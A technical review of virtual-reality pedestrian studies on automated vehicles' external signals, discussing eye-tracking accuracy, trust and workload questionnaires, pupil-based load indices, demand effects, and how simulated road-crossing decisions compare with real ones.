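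Step-in time includes the time the car spends braking. For example, a car that brakes steadily at 2.5 m/s² from 45 km/h stops after 5 seconds. Someone who waits until it has stopped and hesitates for another second has a step-in time of 6 seconds. If the car braked twice as hard, the same hesitation would give a step-in time of 3.5 seconds. Step-in times from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the cars brake in the same way. Also reporting the time from standstill would make comparisons easier.

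Xu and colleagues also counted early steps, meaning steps into the road before the car had fully stopped. Each participant crossed twice in each condition, so the count could only be zero, one or two, which makes small differences hard to detect. The overall test for visual signals was just significant (p = 0.047), but no two signals differed significantly. The count also does not distinguish a step in front of a car rolling at 2 km/h from a step in front of one doing 30 km/h. The log contains the car's speed and distance at the first step, which would separate the two cases.

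Step-in time and early steps are hard to interpret together. Researchers usually see a short step-in time as a benefit and an early step as a risk, but the surest way to shorten step-in time is to step out before the car has stopped. A signal that shortens it may have helped participants understand the car, or it may have led them to trust a car that was still moving. It would help if researchers decided before the experiment how much earlier participants can step out before it counts as a risk.

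### How a headset records gaze

The eye tracker in a headset shines infrared lights on each eye and films the pupil and the lights' reflections on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the reflections, and the software uses this to calculate the direction of gaze. Varjo's *What is eye tracking?* explains that the company uses lights with a distinctive pattern so that the software can match each reflection to its light. The software then combines the data from both eyes into one direction.

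At this point the gaze direction is relative to the headset. The software uses the positions of the headset and of the eye inside it to place the start of a gaze ray in the virtual world, as *Robust Mesh Saliency Ground Truth Acquisition in VR via View Cone Sampling* (2026) describes. The ray runs from the eye until it hits an object, such as a bumper, and the software logs the object or the exact point. The record in *The Detection of Saccadic Eye Movements and Per-Eye Comparisons using Virtual Reality* (2025) contains one ray for each eye and one for both together.

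Eye tracking requires calibration because eyes differ. The participant looks at points at known positions, and the software adjusts its calculation to that person. The calibration can become inaccurate if the headset slips. In *Evaluation of Eye Tracking Signal Quality for Virtual Reality Applications*, Aziz, Lohr and colleagues examined this and other conditions with 78 people. Xu and colleagues checked the calibration at the start of every experimental condition, or eight times per participant.

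A good check shows the participant a target and calculates the angle between the recorded gaze and the true direction of the target:

error = arccos( g · (t − o) / (|g| × |t − o|) )

Here g is the recorded direction, o the position of the eye and t the position of the target. The error is zero if the ray passes through the target.

Gaze alternates between fixations, when it rests on one spot, and saccades, when it jumps to the next. Researchers measure how long people look at something by marking it as an area of interest and adding up the durations of the fixations on it. *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) stores each fixation as an object, a start time and an end time. Xu and colleagues marked the light strip, the display and the rest of the AV as separate areas of interest, and their tracker took 200 readings a second. The 20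 rows a second that Feng and colleagues logged are enough to estimate the total time spent looking at a car, but a saccade can begin and end between two rows.

A participant can also notice something without looking straight at it. A light pulsing on a bumper is visible from the corner of the eye, so a recorded gaze time of zero doesn't prove that the participant missed it. *Robust Mesh Saliency Ground Truth Acquisition in VR via View Cone Sampling* replaces the single ray with a cone that covers the area around the point of gaze. This allows for the width of clear vision but makes it harder to tell which of two neighbouring parts a person was looking at.

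### Tracker accuracy and the size of a light strip

Whether a tracker can distinguish gaze at the strip from gaze at the display depends on how large they appear, measured by their angular size, 2 × arctan(size / (2 × distance)). The table gives the angular sizes of a hypothetical light strip 10 cm high and a car 1.5 m high. The last column shows how far a one-degree error moves the recorded point of gaze.

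| Distance | Strip, 10 cm high | Car, 1.5 m high | Shift from an error of 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.14° | 2.1° | 70 cm |
| 20 m | 0.29° | 4.3° | 35 cm |
| 10 m | 0.57° | 8.6° | 17 cm |
| 5 m | 1.15° | 17.1° | 9 cm |

Varjo's *Eye tracking* states an accuracy of one degree for the XR-4, the headset that Xu and colleagues used. At 20 m, an error of one degree is more than three times the height of the strip, so a look at the strip could be recorded as a look at the display or the road. At 5 m, the strip is slightly larger than the error. Looks at the car as a whole are much easier to identify at every distance.

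Manufacturers' eye-tracking figures can be optimistic. Rocchi, Ferrarotti and Carli (2025) tested two other headsets with 30 users, and their results did not match the manufacturers' data, which came from ideal conditions. Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation*, had 30 people do the same tasks in three headsets, with their heads on a chin rest. The median of participants' average errors was 1.04° in the Meta Quest Pro, 1.50° in the HTC Vive Pro Eye and 2.41° in the HTC Vive Focus Vision. At 20 m, an error of 2.41° shifts the recorded gaze point by 84 cm.

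Errors also grow away from the centre of the view. In the Vive Pro Eye, the median error was 0.55° for a target straight ahead and 2.05° for targets 20° to 25° away. A pedestrian who faces the opposite kerb and glances sideways at a car is looking where the tracker is least accurate. Some people are also much harder to track than others. To cover 95% of the readings from 95% of the participants, Chernysh and colleagues had to allow for an error of 6.7° even with the Quest Pro, an angle that spans more than the height of a car at 20 m.

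They did not test the XR-4, so it may be more or less accurate than these headsets. A laboratory can check by placing small targets at bumper height, 5 m and 20 m away, and measuring each participant's error at each target.

Xu and colleagues count gaze only from the moment the AV is 20 m from the participant's crossing point until the participant steps into the road. They chose this range because the data are more accurate there and because earlier research suggests that, from about this distance, pedestrians look more at the vehicle than at the road ahead of it. The limit removes the worst readings, but those between 20 m and about 6 m still can't reliably show whether a participant is looking at a narrow strip or its surroundings. It also leaves out anything participants learn from watching the AV when it is more than 20 m away.

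The condition in which the display was off helps show how reliable gaze times are for small areas. With no visual signal, participants still looked at the switched-off display for an average of 0.90 seconds, compared with 1.93 seconds when it showed text. People look at the front of a car anyway, and tracking errors probably add to the total. The text therefore attracted about one extra second of gaze, so the full 1.93 seconds shouldn't be counted as time spent reading it.

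Another of Xu and colleagues' measures, the percentage of gaze on the vehicle that falls on active signals, needs similar care to interpret. They counted gaze on the strip when only the strip was active, and gaze on both the strip and the display when text or a symbol was active too. The percentage was higher with the display active, but a larger area would collect more gaze even if people looked at the car in the same way.

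An eye tracker's average error doesn't show every problem with its data. Chernysh and colleagues found that the Quest Pro sometimes stopped delivering new readings, once for 6.04 seconds, which is longer than most people in a crossing study spend looking at the car. Some of these pauses began with repeats of the last reading, which would count as a steady stare if they weren't filtered out. When participants closed their eyes for two seconds, the headset marked every reading as valid while the recorded gaze drifted by almost ten degrees, usually downwards. In a street scene, that could look like a glance at the road. The researchers recommend checking for repeated time stamps and readings taken with closed eyes, and identifying the kind of data loss.

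Some errors may differ between the groups or scenes a study compares. The *Introduction to the Special Thematic Issue "Virtual Reality and Eye Tracking"* summarises a test by Schuetz and Fiehler in which glasses made the Vive Pro Eye less accurate. If one group wears glasses more often, its gaze data will be less accurate. Zito and colleagues therefore did well to report accuracy separately for younger (1.28°) and older (1.52°) participants.

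Brightness can also affect the accuracy of gaze recordings. *The effect of pupil size on data quality in head-mounted eye trackers* (Salari, Niehorster and colleagues, 2025) describes how the recorded gaze can shift when the pupil changes size, even if the eye has not turned. In Chernysh and colleagues' experiment, the Vive Pro Eye's error rose by 0.70° in a later block with a darker background. Pupils were larger in that block, but the people whose pupils grew most did not have the largest increase in error, so the cause is uncertain. Studies that compare night and day scenes should check accuracy in both.

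### Gaze time depends on waiting time

Xu and colleagues' participants looked at the AV for an average of 4.69 seconds when it showed no visual signal and 3.68 seconds when it showed the strip and a symbol. They also stepped into the road sooner with the symbol, after 6.09 seconds instead of 7.10. Both times fell by 1.01 seconds. Leaving the kerb earlier gave participants less time to look, so the drop of more than a fifth in gaze time doesn't show that the symbol reduced their need to study the car.

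The share of time spent looking at the car was 66% (4.69 / 7.10) without a signal and 60% (3.68 / 6.09) with the symbol, a difference of only about six percentage points.

Even these percentages are rough, because the two time windows differ. Step-in time starts when the car begins to brake, and the gaze count starts when it is 20 m away. If the car took 1.2 seconds from the start of braking to the 20 m mark, the gaze windows would be 5.9 and 4.9 seconds long, and the shares would be 79% and 75%. The ratio of two averages can also differ from the average of each person's ratio. Researchers could avoid both problems by calculating the share for each crossing, with the same start and end for both measurements.

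Feng and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that a signal changes where people look. They measured the total time that 54 participants spent looking at the vehicle over the whole crossing, including the walk. Both a pedestrian sign on the windscreen and a zebra crossing projected onto the road reduced this time. Neither significantly affected waiting time or crossing time. A shorter wait is therefore less likely to explain the reduction than it is in Xu and colleagues' data, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that waiting times were equal.

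### What a longer look can mean

Feng and colleagues take the shorter gaze as a sign that the signals quickly gave people enough information. That is plausible, but people may instead have looked less because they trusted the signal and stopped monitoring the car. Whether looking less is good depends on whether the car stops, and in their experiment it always did.

Longer looks are just as ambiguous. People may keep watching a car because they are waiting for it to stop, because they don't understand the symbol on its display, or because they have never seen a car with a display before. Feng and colleagues' participants looked at the AV for longer at a T-junction than on a straight path, and the researchers suggest that people were unsure which way it would turn. When two people crossed together, the one further from the car looked at it less and spent more time looking at the other pedestrian.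 That person may have been relying on the other to judge the car, but could seem inattentive if only gaze at the vehicle were measured. Xu and colleagues' deaf and hard of hearing participants looked at the car for longer than the hearing participants, but the reason can't be determined from gaze duration alone.

Researchers can narrow down the explanations with data they already have. Interest in a new display should fade over the session, so plotting gaze time by trial would help to identify it. Cautious participants should watch the car mainly while it is moving, whereas someone still looking at the display two seconds after the car has stopped is more likely to be confused by it. Asking participants what they thought the signal meant, right after they first saw it, would test for confusion more directly than eye tracking.

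## Measuring trust, perceived safety and mental load

Researchers ask participants whether they trusted a car, felt safe in front of it or struggled to work out what it was doing, because records of gaze and walking don't show this. They usually do so with short questionnaires after each condition. Both experiments by Xu's group used the same questionnaires for trust, perceived safety and acceptance but measured mental load in different ways.

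### Trust

The trust questions come from Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire. It has 19 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Xu's group used the two statements that measure trust and the four that measure understandability.

| Scale | Statement | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I trust the system." | As answered |
| Trust | "I can rely on the system." | As answered |
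| Understandability | "The system state was always clear to me." | As answered |
| Understandability | "I was able to understand why things happened." | As answered |
| Understandability | "The system reacts unpredictably." | Reversed |
| Understandability | It is difficult to tell what the system will do next. | Reversed |

The score for each scale is the average of the answers to its statements. For a reversed statement, the researcher first subtracts the answer from 6. Someone who answers 4, 5, 2 and 3 to the four understandability statements, in the order of the table, scores (4 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 4.

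Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, based on the expectation that it will perform an action that matters to the user. None of the 19 statements in Körber's questionnaire mentions vulnerability. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), a review in the HRI Scale Database's collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, concludes that the final statements do not capture this definition. The questionnaire met eight of the review's 13 criteria. The review also notes that Körber added two statements after finishing the analysis, so the published evidence doesn't cover all 19.

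When Körber tested the questionnaire on automated driving, people gave an unreliable system lower scores than a reliable one. A driver may use such a system for an hour, but a pedestrian meets a car for a few seconds and may not know whether "the system" refers to the car, the light on its bumper or both. Ratings can depend on which one people have in mind. In an experiment described below, participants rated their trust in a car's display at 4.29 out of 5 on average, but their confidence in the car itself at 3.79.

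The two scales can also give different results. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, average trust rose from 3.30 with no visual signal to 4.30 with the light strip and text, but understandability did not change significantly. In the noise experiment, a bell or speech also raised trust but not understandability. A car that stops in front of somebody is fairly easy to understand without any signal, which may explain why understandability did not change. It also makes the rise in trust weak evidence that the signals helped people understand the car.

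### Trust that the car deserves

High trust is desirable only if the car is reliable. Trust is warranted, or calibrated, when it matches how reliable the system is. Overtrust exceeds that level and can lead a pedestrian to step in front of a car that isn't going to stop. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) centre their model on how accurately people judge a system.

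A trust score can't show whether trust is warranted. If the virtual car always stops when its light pulses, participants in that experiment are right to trust the light completely. To study calibration, or how well trust matches reliability, researchers have to vary how reliable the signal is. For example, one group could see a signal that is always right and another group one that is wrong in a fifth of the trials. If both groups gave the signal the same average trust score, their trust would not reflect the difference in reliability.

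*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) tested the effect of a single false signal on pedestrians. Eighteen people wearing an HTC Vive walked along a virtual pavement until a waste container blocked their way and they had to step into the road. A driverless car appeared 39 m away, travelling at 30 km/h. A green figure on its grille meant that it would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would drive on. Each person did this 12 times. The display was always right for nine participants, but for the other nine it was wrong in the ninth trial. After every trial, participants heard three questions through the headphones and rated their safety, their trust in the display and their confidence in the car from 1 to 5.

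Participants did what the display indicated in all 207 trials where it was correct, and waited in all nine where it was false. Some saw a yellow hand on a car that then stopped, and stayed on the pavement even though they could have crossed. Ratings fell sharply in the trial with the false display and recovered in the next. At the end, seven of the nine misled participants said the car had behaved as expected.

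Holländer and colleagues interpret the high initial ratings and the quick recovery as a basis for overtrust. The participants' behaviour is less alarming, because none of the four or five who saw a false green figure walked out in front of the moving car. The recovery could also be reasonable, since a display that makes one mistake in 12 trials is usually right.

The statistics don't support the claim that a single malfunction severely affects perceived safety and confidence. The test compared all the ratings from the group misled by a false signal with all the ratings from the other group, and the misled group's averages were higher (4.31 against 3.88 for safety, and 4.01 against 3.56 for confidence). They must have given higher ratings in the trials without a false signal, so the difference can't be an effect of the malfunction. The test also treated the 216 ratings as independent, although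 each person gave 12 of them. The published effect sizes of 0.74 and 0.91 match the test statistic divided by the square root of nine, the number of people in a group. Dividing by the square root of 216, the number of ratings tested, gives 0.15 and 0.19.

Stronger evidence of overtrust comes from a CAVE study. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) gave 60 people 50 trials each. A band of white light around the car pulsed when it was going to yield, and this signal was always accurate in the first 36 trials. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h and arrived less than three seconds later. Of the 53 people in the main analysis, 35% were on the road when it passed.

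These participants had seen far more correct signals than those in Holländer and colleagues' experiment, and they had less time to notice that the car wasn't braking. Either difference could explain why a third of them walked into the road when nobody in the earlier experiment did. General recklessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had excluded seven people who repeatedly stepped in front of cars that gave no signal and did not yield.

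Trust fell to around 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 after the false signal, then recovered on the next trials. In one of the two groups, average ratings of risk, understanding and trust in the following block did not differ significantly from those before the false signal. People in that group still entered the road later than before, a change that the ratings alone would not have shown.

### Perceived safety

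Xu's group measured perceived safety with four pairs of opposite words from earlier work by Stefanie Faas and colleagues. Participants chose one of seven points between the words in each pair.

| −3 | +3 |
|---|---|
| Anxious | Relaxed |
| Agitated | Calm |
| Unsafe | Safe |
| Timid | Confident |

The score is the average of the four answers, but only one pair mentions safety, and the other three describe a mood. A person can feel calm because a car is safe or because it is virtual, and the score is the same in both cases.

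A single rating given after a crossing also combines everything the participant felt during it. Someone who felt uneasy until the car had almost stopped and then relaxed may give the same answer, +1, as someone who felt fairly safe throughout.

Continuous ratings can show whether people start to feel safe when the car's light comes on, when the car brakes or only when it has stopped. The participant moves a handheld slider towards one end when feeling safe to cross and towards the other when feeling unsafe, and the software logs its position together with the car's speed and distance. In a simpler version, participants press a button when they feel safe to cross. De Clercq and colleagues used this method in an experiment that Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite, and people were more inclined to cross when a signal came on before the car had started to brake.

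Slider ratings lag behind the car's approach because people need time to notice a feeling and move their thumb. Continuous rating also makes them watch the car more closely than they would on an ordinary street, and they usually stand still while doing it. One solution is to use the slider in some trials and let people walk across in others without rating as they walk.

### Acceptance

The van der Laan acceptance scale consists of nine word pairs, scored from −2 to +2. Five, such as useful–useless and assisting–worthless, measure usefulness, and four, such as pleasant–unpleasant and likeable–irritating, measure satisfaction. The researcher reverses the scores for some pairs so that a higher score is always better, then averages the usefulness and satisfaction scores separately.

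Keeping the two scores separate helps with sounds, which people may find both useful and irritating. However, the scale was designed for equipment in cars, and one of its usefulness pairs, "raising alertness" and "sleep-inducing", makes little sense for a light on a bumper. It's also unclear what people are judging when the car shows no signal. In that condition, participants in the first experiment by Xu's group gave an average usefulness score of 0.07 without speech and 0.84 with it.

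### Mental load

The simplest measure of mental load is one question from NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire with six scales. Participants mark how mentally demanding the task was on a 21-point scale from very low to very high. Some researchers convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, so researchers have to report which range they used.

In Xu and colleagues' noise experiment, the average mental load score was 4.44 on the quiet street and 5.78 on the loud one. The difference was statistically significant, but both values are near the bottom of the scale. Crossing one lane in front of a car that always stops isn't very demanding, so a helpful signal can't lower the score much. With a single question, researchers also can't check whether a person's answers are consistent. Participants could also take "the task" to mean walking, deciding when to go or trying to hear a voice over the noise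 of a building site.

The first experiment used the Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity instead. Pupils widen slightly during mental effort, and they also fluctuate all the time. The index, developed by Andrew Duchowski and colleagues, is based on the fluctuations. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Remove blinks from the record of pupil diameter, with a margin on each side, because a half-closed eyelid makes the pupil look smaller.
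2. Use a wavelet transform to separate the record into changes at different speeds. Level 1 contains the fastest changes, and each further level contains changes about half as fast.
3. Take the values at level 1 (high frequency) and at half the highest level that the length of the record allows, rounded down (low frequency). Divide the values at level j by √(2^j) to put them on a common scale.
4. Divide each low-frequency value by the high-frequency value from the same moment.
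5. Find the peaks in the absolute size of this ratio.
6. Apply a threshold to the peaks, calculated from their standard deviation σ and their number n as σ × √(2 log n).
7. Count the peaks that remain and divide by the length of the record in seconds.

A lower index indicates a higher load. If 18 peaks remain from a 60-second record, the index is 0.30 per second, and if 12 remain, it is 0.20, which suggests a higher load.

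The index depends on the length of the record. At 200 readings a second, a six-second crossing allows only five levels with the wavelet that Duchowski and colleagues used, so the low-frequency values come from level 2, which covers 25 to 50 changes a second. A pupil can't change size that fast, so an index from one crossing would contain mostly measurement noise. With a one-minute record, the low-frequency values come from level 4, which covers about 6 to 12 changes a second and is still fast for a pupil. Records of different lengths may use different levels, so researchers should compare only records of similar length.

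The other difficulty is that brightness can affect the pupil much more than mental effort does. Pupil diameter can change by several millimetres between darkness and bright light, but usually changes by only a few tenths of a millimetre with mental effort. A steady difference in brightness affects the index less than it affects average diameter, because the index is based on fluctuations. Changes in brightness during a trial are harder to deal with. The pupil widens when a participant glances from a bright sky to a dark road, and a light strip that pulses once a second can make it narrow and widen in time with the pulses. The response to the pulses occurs only when the signal is on, so a researcher could mistake it for an effect of the signal on mental load.

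Researchers can measure the effect of brightness on the index by showing participants the same vehicle approach again and asking them only to watch. If the index still differs between signals, brightness is a likely cause. Keeping the displays and the background equally bright helps reduce this effect.

### When ratings and physiology disagree

Xu and colleagues found no main effect of visual signals, speech, or hearing group on the pupil index. One interaction was just significant (p = 0.046), but no two conditions differed when compared directly. The noise experiment found differences with the NASA-TLX question. Neither experiment used both measures, so their results don't show that the two measures conflict.

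Suppose a study uses both a rating of mental load and a pupil-based index, and a new signal lowers the rating but leaves the index unchanged. The signal may have made the task feel easier without reducing the effort, or the index may be too noisy to detect the reduction. A test with a known difference in load can help separate these explanations. For instance, participants could cross once normally and once while counting backwards in threes. If the index doesn't change even then, its failure to change with the signal isn't evidence that effort stayed the same. If the index changes but the rating doesn't, researchers should first rule out a difference in brightness.

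*Rethinking infrastructure design* (Guo, Angulo and colleagues, 2023) shows that safety ratings can diverge from other measures. Fifty-one people crossed a virtual road at a painted crossing, at a crossing with a flashing beacon, and using a phone app that asked approaching cars to stop. They rated the beacon safest, at 4.56 out of 5, followed by the app at 3.6 and the painted crossing at 3.0. But crossing time, eye movements and heart rate did not differ significantly between the beacon and the app. In each of these two conditions, ten of 49 people stopped halfway to see what the car would do.

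Guo and colleagues point out that beacons already exist on some roads, while seven participants said they were unsure what would happen after they pressed the button in the app. The rating may therefore partly reflect experience with real beacons.

### Why richer signals get higher ratings

People who try several signals in a row can see what the researchers have changed. In the first experiment by Xu's group, the display stayed dark in some conditions, which may look unfinished or broken to someone who has seen it working. Ratings may also show what psychologists call a demand effect, where participants guess that the researchers hope the new signals will do well and rate them higher without meaning to mislead anyone.

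The results are what one would expect if such effects were present, although they don't prove it.

| Visual signal | Trust (1 to 5) | Usefulness (−2 to +2) | Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Step-in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 7.10 s |
| Light strip | 3.78 | 1.06 | 1.30 | 6.36 s |
| Light strip and text | 4.30 | 1.51 | 2.12 | 6.03 s |
| Light strip and symbol | 4.25 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 6.09 s |

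Adding text or a symbol to the strip raised all three ratings significantly, but step-in time did not differ significantly between the three signals. Speech also raised the ratings but did not make people step out sooner. In the noise experiment, a bell or speech improved trust, usefulness and perceived safety but had no significant effect on gaze or step-in time.

There are also innocent explanations. Text can reassure people who would have crossed at the same moment anyway, which is a real benefit. The car's braking also limits how much behaviour can change, because someone who always waits for a complete stop can't start sooner, however clear the signal is. A small study can also easily miss a modest effect. *Increasing Pedestrian Safety Using External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Signalling Hazards* (Colley, Li and Rukzio, 2021) describes a virtual reality experiment with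 only 20 people. Participants preferred warnings on the vehicle to warnings on the pavement, and the display caught their attention, but overall crossing time did not change significantly.

Participants don't rate every added feature highly. *External HMI for self-driving vehicles* (Faas, Mathis and Baumann, 2020) reports that people thought extra information about what the car had perceived was a gimmick. In the focus groups held by Xu's group, the light that points at the pedestrian came last, with an average trust rating of 1.96. A high rating for text therefore probably reflects more than its novelty, but the researcher can't tell how much more from the rating alone.

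### Ways to reduce the bias

The most direct remedy is a between-group design, in which each person sees only one signal and so can't compare it with another, but this needs many more participants. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9 and two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference requires about 28 people when everyone rates both signals, but about 100 in total when they are split into two groups. Smaller groups may differ from the start, as Holländer and colleagues' groups of nine evidently did.

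Ratings, like crossing times, are more informative if the car sometimes drives on. If it always stops, participants can give high trust ratings without having learnt whether the signal is useful. In five of the 31 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, the car yielded in every trial, while in 22 it could either yield or drive on. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had the car drive on in four of every 12 ordinary trials, so the light gave participants information they needed. Trials with a false signal are a harder test of trust, but they change how people respond afterwards, so they belong at the end of a session, followed by an explanation.

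How researchers ask questions can affect the answers and who can take part. Kaleefathullah and colleagues displayed the questions inside the virtual scene after each trial, so people answered while they still remembered the car. But participants had to say their answers aloud to the experimenter, which may make it harder to criticise a design. Spoken questions can also exclude deaf participants, who may need them in a sign language. Answering with a controller inside the scene lets participants respond without speaking to the researcher.

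Repeated sessions, a week or two apart, show whether a good rating outlasts the novelty of a display. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) followed trust during early use of automated driving in a simulator, including its dip and recovery after a malfunction. An hour in a laboratory is still a short time to learn about something people may later meet every day. The second session should include the condition without a signal, because growing comfort with the headset could otherwise look like growing trust in the signal.

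Presence questionnaires measure how strongly participants felt they were in the virtual street. Witmer and Singer's widely used questionnaire includes questions about how natural it felt to interact with the scene. Guo and colleagues used three simpler questions, scored from 1 to 5, and got averages of 4.71 for the scale of the scene, 4.53 for immersion and 4.31 for consistency with real crossings.

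A high presence score doesn't remove demand effects, and people may inflate the score itself to please the researcher. A high score also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants reported high presence overall, yet seven of the 60 were on the road or already across when the car passed in more than a third of the trials where it didn't yield. Presence scores are more useful for comparing participants within a study. If a signal improves trust only among people who barely felt they were in a street, the researcher has good reason to doubt the improvement.

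## How crossing decisions in virtual reality compare with decisions at a real road

Researchers can check a pedestrian simulator by comparing how people cross a real road and a virtual copy of it, but safety concerns rarely allow the full comparison. Some researchers let participants take only a single step at the real road, some have them signal when crossing would no longer be safe, and others film strangers who are crossing anyway. These compromises explain a good part of the disagreement between the studies, all of which used conventional cars.

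### A test track, a CAVE and a headset

Schneider and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. Their real road was a car park at the Technical University of Munich with one straight lane, 4.8 m wide. Two cars drove past from the right at a constant 30 or 50 km/h, between one and five seconds apart. Participants stepped forward if they thought the gap was long enough to cross, but did not walk across. The researchers then recreated the car park in software, matching the model and colour of the cars, and showed it in a CAVE and in an HTC Vive Pro, a headset from 2018. Each setting had its own group of 30 people aged 20 to 35, and each person judged 20 gaps.

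Participants accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track, 45.0% in the CAVE and 36.0% in the headset. The track and CAVE averages are close because opposite differences at short and long gaps almost cancelled out. At 50 km/h, people accepted more of the two-second gaps in the CAVE than on the track (18% compared with 7%), but fewer of the four-second gaps. The differences are clearest for medium gaps, where people are least certain.

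| Gap | Car speed | Test track | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 30 km/h | 43% | 38% | 18% |
| 3 s | 50 km/h | 51% | 50% | 28% |
| 4 s | 30 km/h | 85% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 s | 50 km/h | 85% | 78% | 73% |

At 30 km/h, the headset group was clearly more reluctant to cross. At 50 km/h, the difference from the track was smaller and not significant at the stricter threshold the researchers used to account for multiple comparisons.

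The cars' speed made almost no difference to how many gaps people accepted on the track, but in both simulators people accepted more gaps when the cars were faster. A faster car is further away for the same gap in seconds, so the simulator groups seem to have judged partly by distance.

The effect of speed was significant in the CAVE (p = 0.02) and the headset (p = 0.04) but not on the track (p = 0.10). This doesn't show that the effect differed between the simulators and the track. The estimated effects were 2.0 on the track and about 3 in each simulator, with wide confidence intervals that mostly overlap. The evidence for a difference is stronger for safety margins, where the statistical model found that the effect of speed depended on the setting.

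Both simulator groups also started later than the track group, most of whom set off before the first car had completely passed. For a three-second gap, the CAVE group started 0.44 seconds later at 30 km/h and 0.51 at 50 km/h, and the headset group started about 0.4 seconds later at both speeds. Only the CAVE group started later when the gap was longer, by about 0.1 seconds for each extra second of gap. This CAVE had no image on the floor, so a car disappeared from view while it was directly in front of the participant. People may have waited for it to reappear, which would explain a later start but not why the delay grew with the gap.

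Based on the calculated safety margins, 11 of the gaps accepted on the track (3.8%) would have ended in a collision, compared with 31 in the CAVE (11.5%) and six in the headset (2.8%). The headset and track rates are similar even though people behaved differently. In the headset, they started late but mostly avoided collisions because they had refused nearly all of the short gaps.

The track is also an imperfect standard. Participants there said they would take more risks in ordinary traffic, while those in the simulators thought they would be more careful in it. The track was in Germany and both simulators were in France, so nationality could also have contributed to the difference. Schneider and colleagues think this unlikely, because the few studies comparing the two countries suggest similar attitudes to risk and, if anything, more patience among Germans, which would have made the track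 group accept fewer gaps rather than more.

### Correlation without agreement

Schwebel, Gaines and Severson (2008), in *Validation of virtual reality as a tool to understand and prevent child pedestrian injury*, tested 102 children and 74 adults at a real road and in a virtual copy of it. In the virtual version, participants stood on an artificial kerb in front of three monitors, without a headset, and stepped down onto a pressure plate when they wanted to cross. They then watched a figure cross the road at their own walking speed, measured beforehand. At the real road, the children only called out or took two steps towards the road when they would have crossed. The adults did both tasks and also crossed the road.

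Behaviour in the simulator correlated significantly with behaviour at the real road among both children and adults, and the researchers took this as evidence that the simulator was valid. But a correlation only shows that people rank in roughly the same order in both settings. If three people chose gaps of 10, 12 and 14 seconds at a real road and 5, 6 and 7 seconds in a simulator, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone's gap was half as long in the simulator.

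Something similar happened to the adults. In *Design and Validation Techniques for Highly Immersive Simulator Systems*, Feldstein (2020) obtained the original data and compared the actual values for 72 of the adults.

| Average for 72 adults | Real road | Monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Gap chosen | 14.65 s | 9.72 s |
| Start after the previous car had passed | 0.58 s | 0.84 s |
| Time needed to cross | 4.73 s | 5.50 s |
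| Time left before the next car | 8.95 s | 4.97 s |

All four differences are statistically significant. On the real road, some people set off before the previous car had passed, which nobody did in front of the monitors.

Feldstein concludes that people behaved much more riskily in the simulator. They probably did take more risks there, but the size of the difference is doubtful. The adults walked across the real road but took only a step in the simulator, and Qi and Menozzi's participants accepted far shorter gaps when they stepped than when they crossed. Real traffic is also irregular and sometimes leaves a very long gap. If the programmed traffic rarely left more than ten seconds, even a cautious person couldn't have chosen a gap of fifteen.

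The virtual averages are also inconsistent with each other. Someone who starts 0.84 seconds into a 9.72-second gap and takes 5.50 seconds to cross has 3.4 seconds left, not the reported average of 4.97. Traffic came from both directions, so the measures may refer to different cars.

### Stepping back from an approaching car

Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, reversed the task. Their 30 participants stood at the edge of the road, ready to cross, as a car approached, and stepped back when crossing no longer seemed safe. Every participant did this both on a real road and in a headset, so differences between groups of people can't explain the result. The order of the two settings made no difference.

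Schneider and colleagues found that people let a virtual car come closer than a real one, to an average of about 2 seconds before it would have arrived, compared with 2.8 seconds at the real road. People seemed to base their decisions on the time left at the real road, but on the car's distance in the headset, where they neglected its speed. A person who always steps back when the car is 20 m away has 2.4 seconds before it arrives at 30 km/h, but only 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h.

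The usual counterexample is an experiment by Bhagavathula and colleagues (2018), in *The Reality of Virtual Reality*. Participants in matching real and virtual settings stated whether they would cross, estimated the speed and distance of an approaching car, and rated how safe crossing would be. Schneider and colleagues cite it as evidence that virtual reality makes people more reluctant to cross, because fewer participants intended to cross in the virtual setting than in the real one (26.5%). But this difference may be due to chance. *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, a report describing the same tasks, found no significant difference in intention to cross, distance estimates or perceived risk. Only speed estimates and presence differed significantly. The report recommends the method for car speeds of up to 25 mph (40 km/h).

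### Comparisons with everyday crossings

Angulo and colleagues (2023) found the closest agreement between virtual and real crossings, in *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool for understanding and evaluating pedestrian safety*. They rebuilt a real crossing between two junctions and compared behaviour in the simulator with pedestrians' everyday behaviour at the real site. The median accepted gap was 8.05 seconds on the street and 8.20 seconds in virtual reality. Average walking speed was 3.32 mph (1.48 m/s) on the street and 3.52 mph (1.57 m/s) in virtual reality. Neither difference was significant.

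The difference of 0.15 seconds is small, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference. The length of the gaps is a more serious limitation. At 1.48 m/s a person walks almost 12 m in 8.05 seconds, more than three lanes of ordinary width, so many of these decisions must have been easy. People tend to agree about easy decisions in any setting. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, too, participants accepted at least 90% of the five-second gaps in all three settings, and the mismatch was in the harder gaps of three and four seconds.

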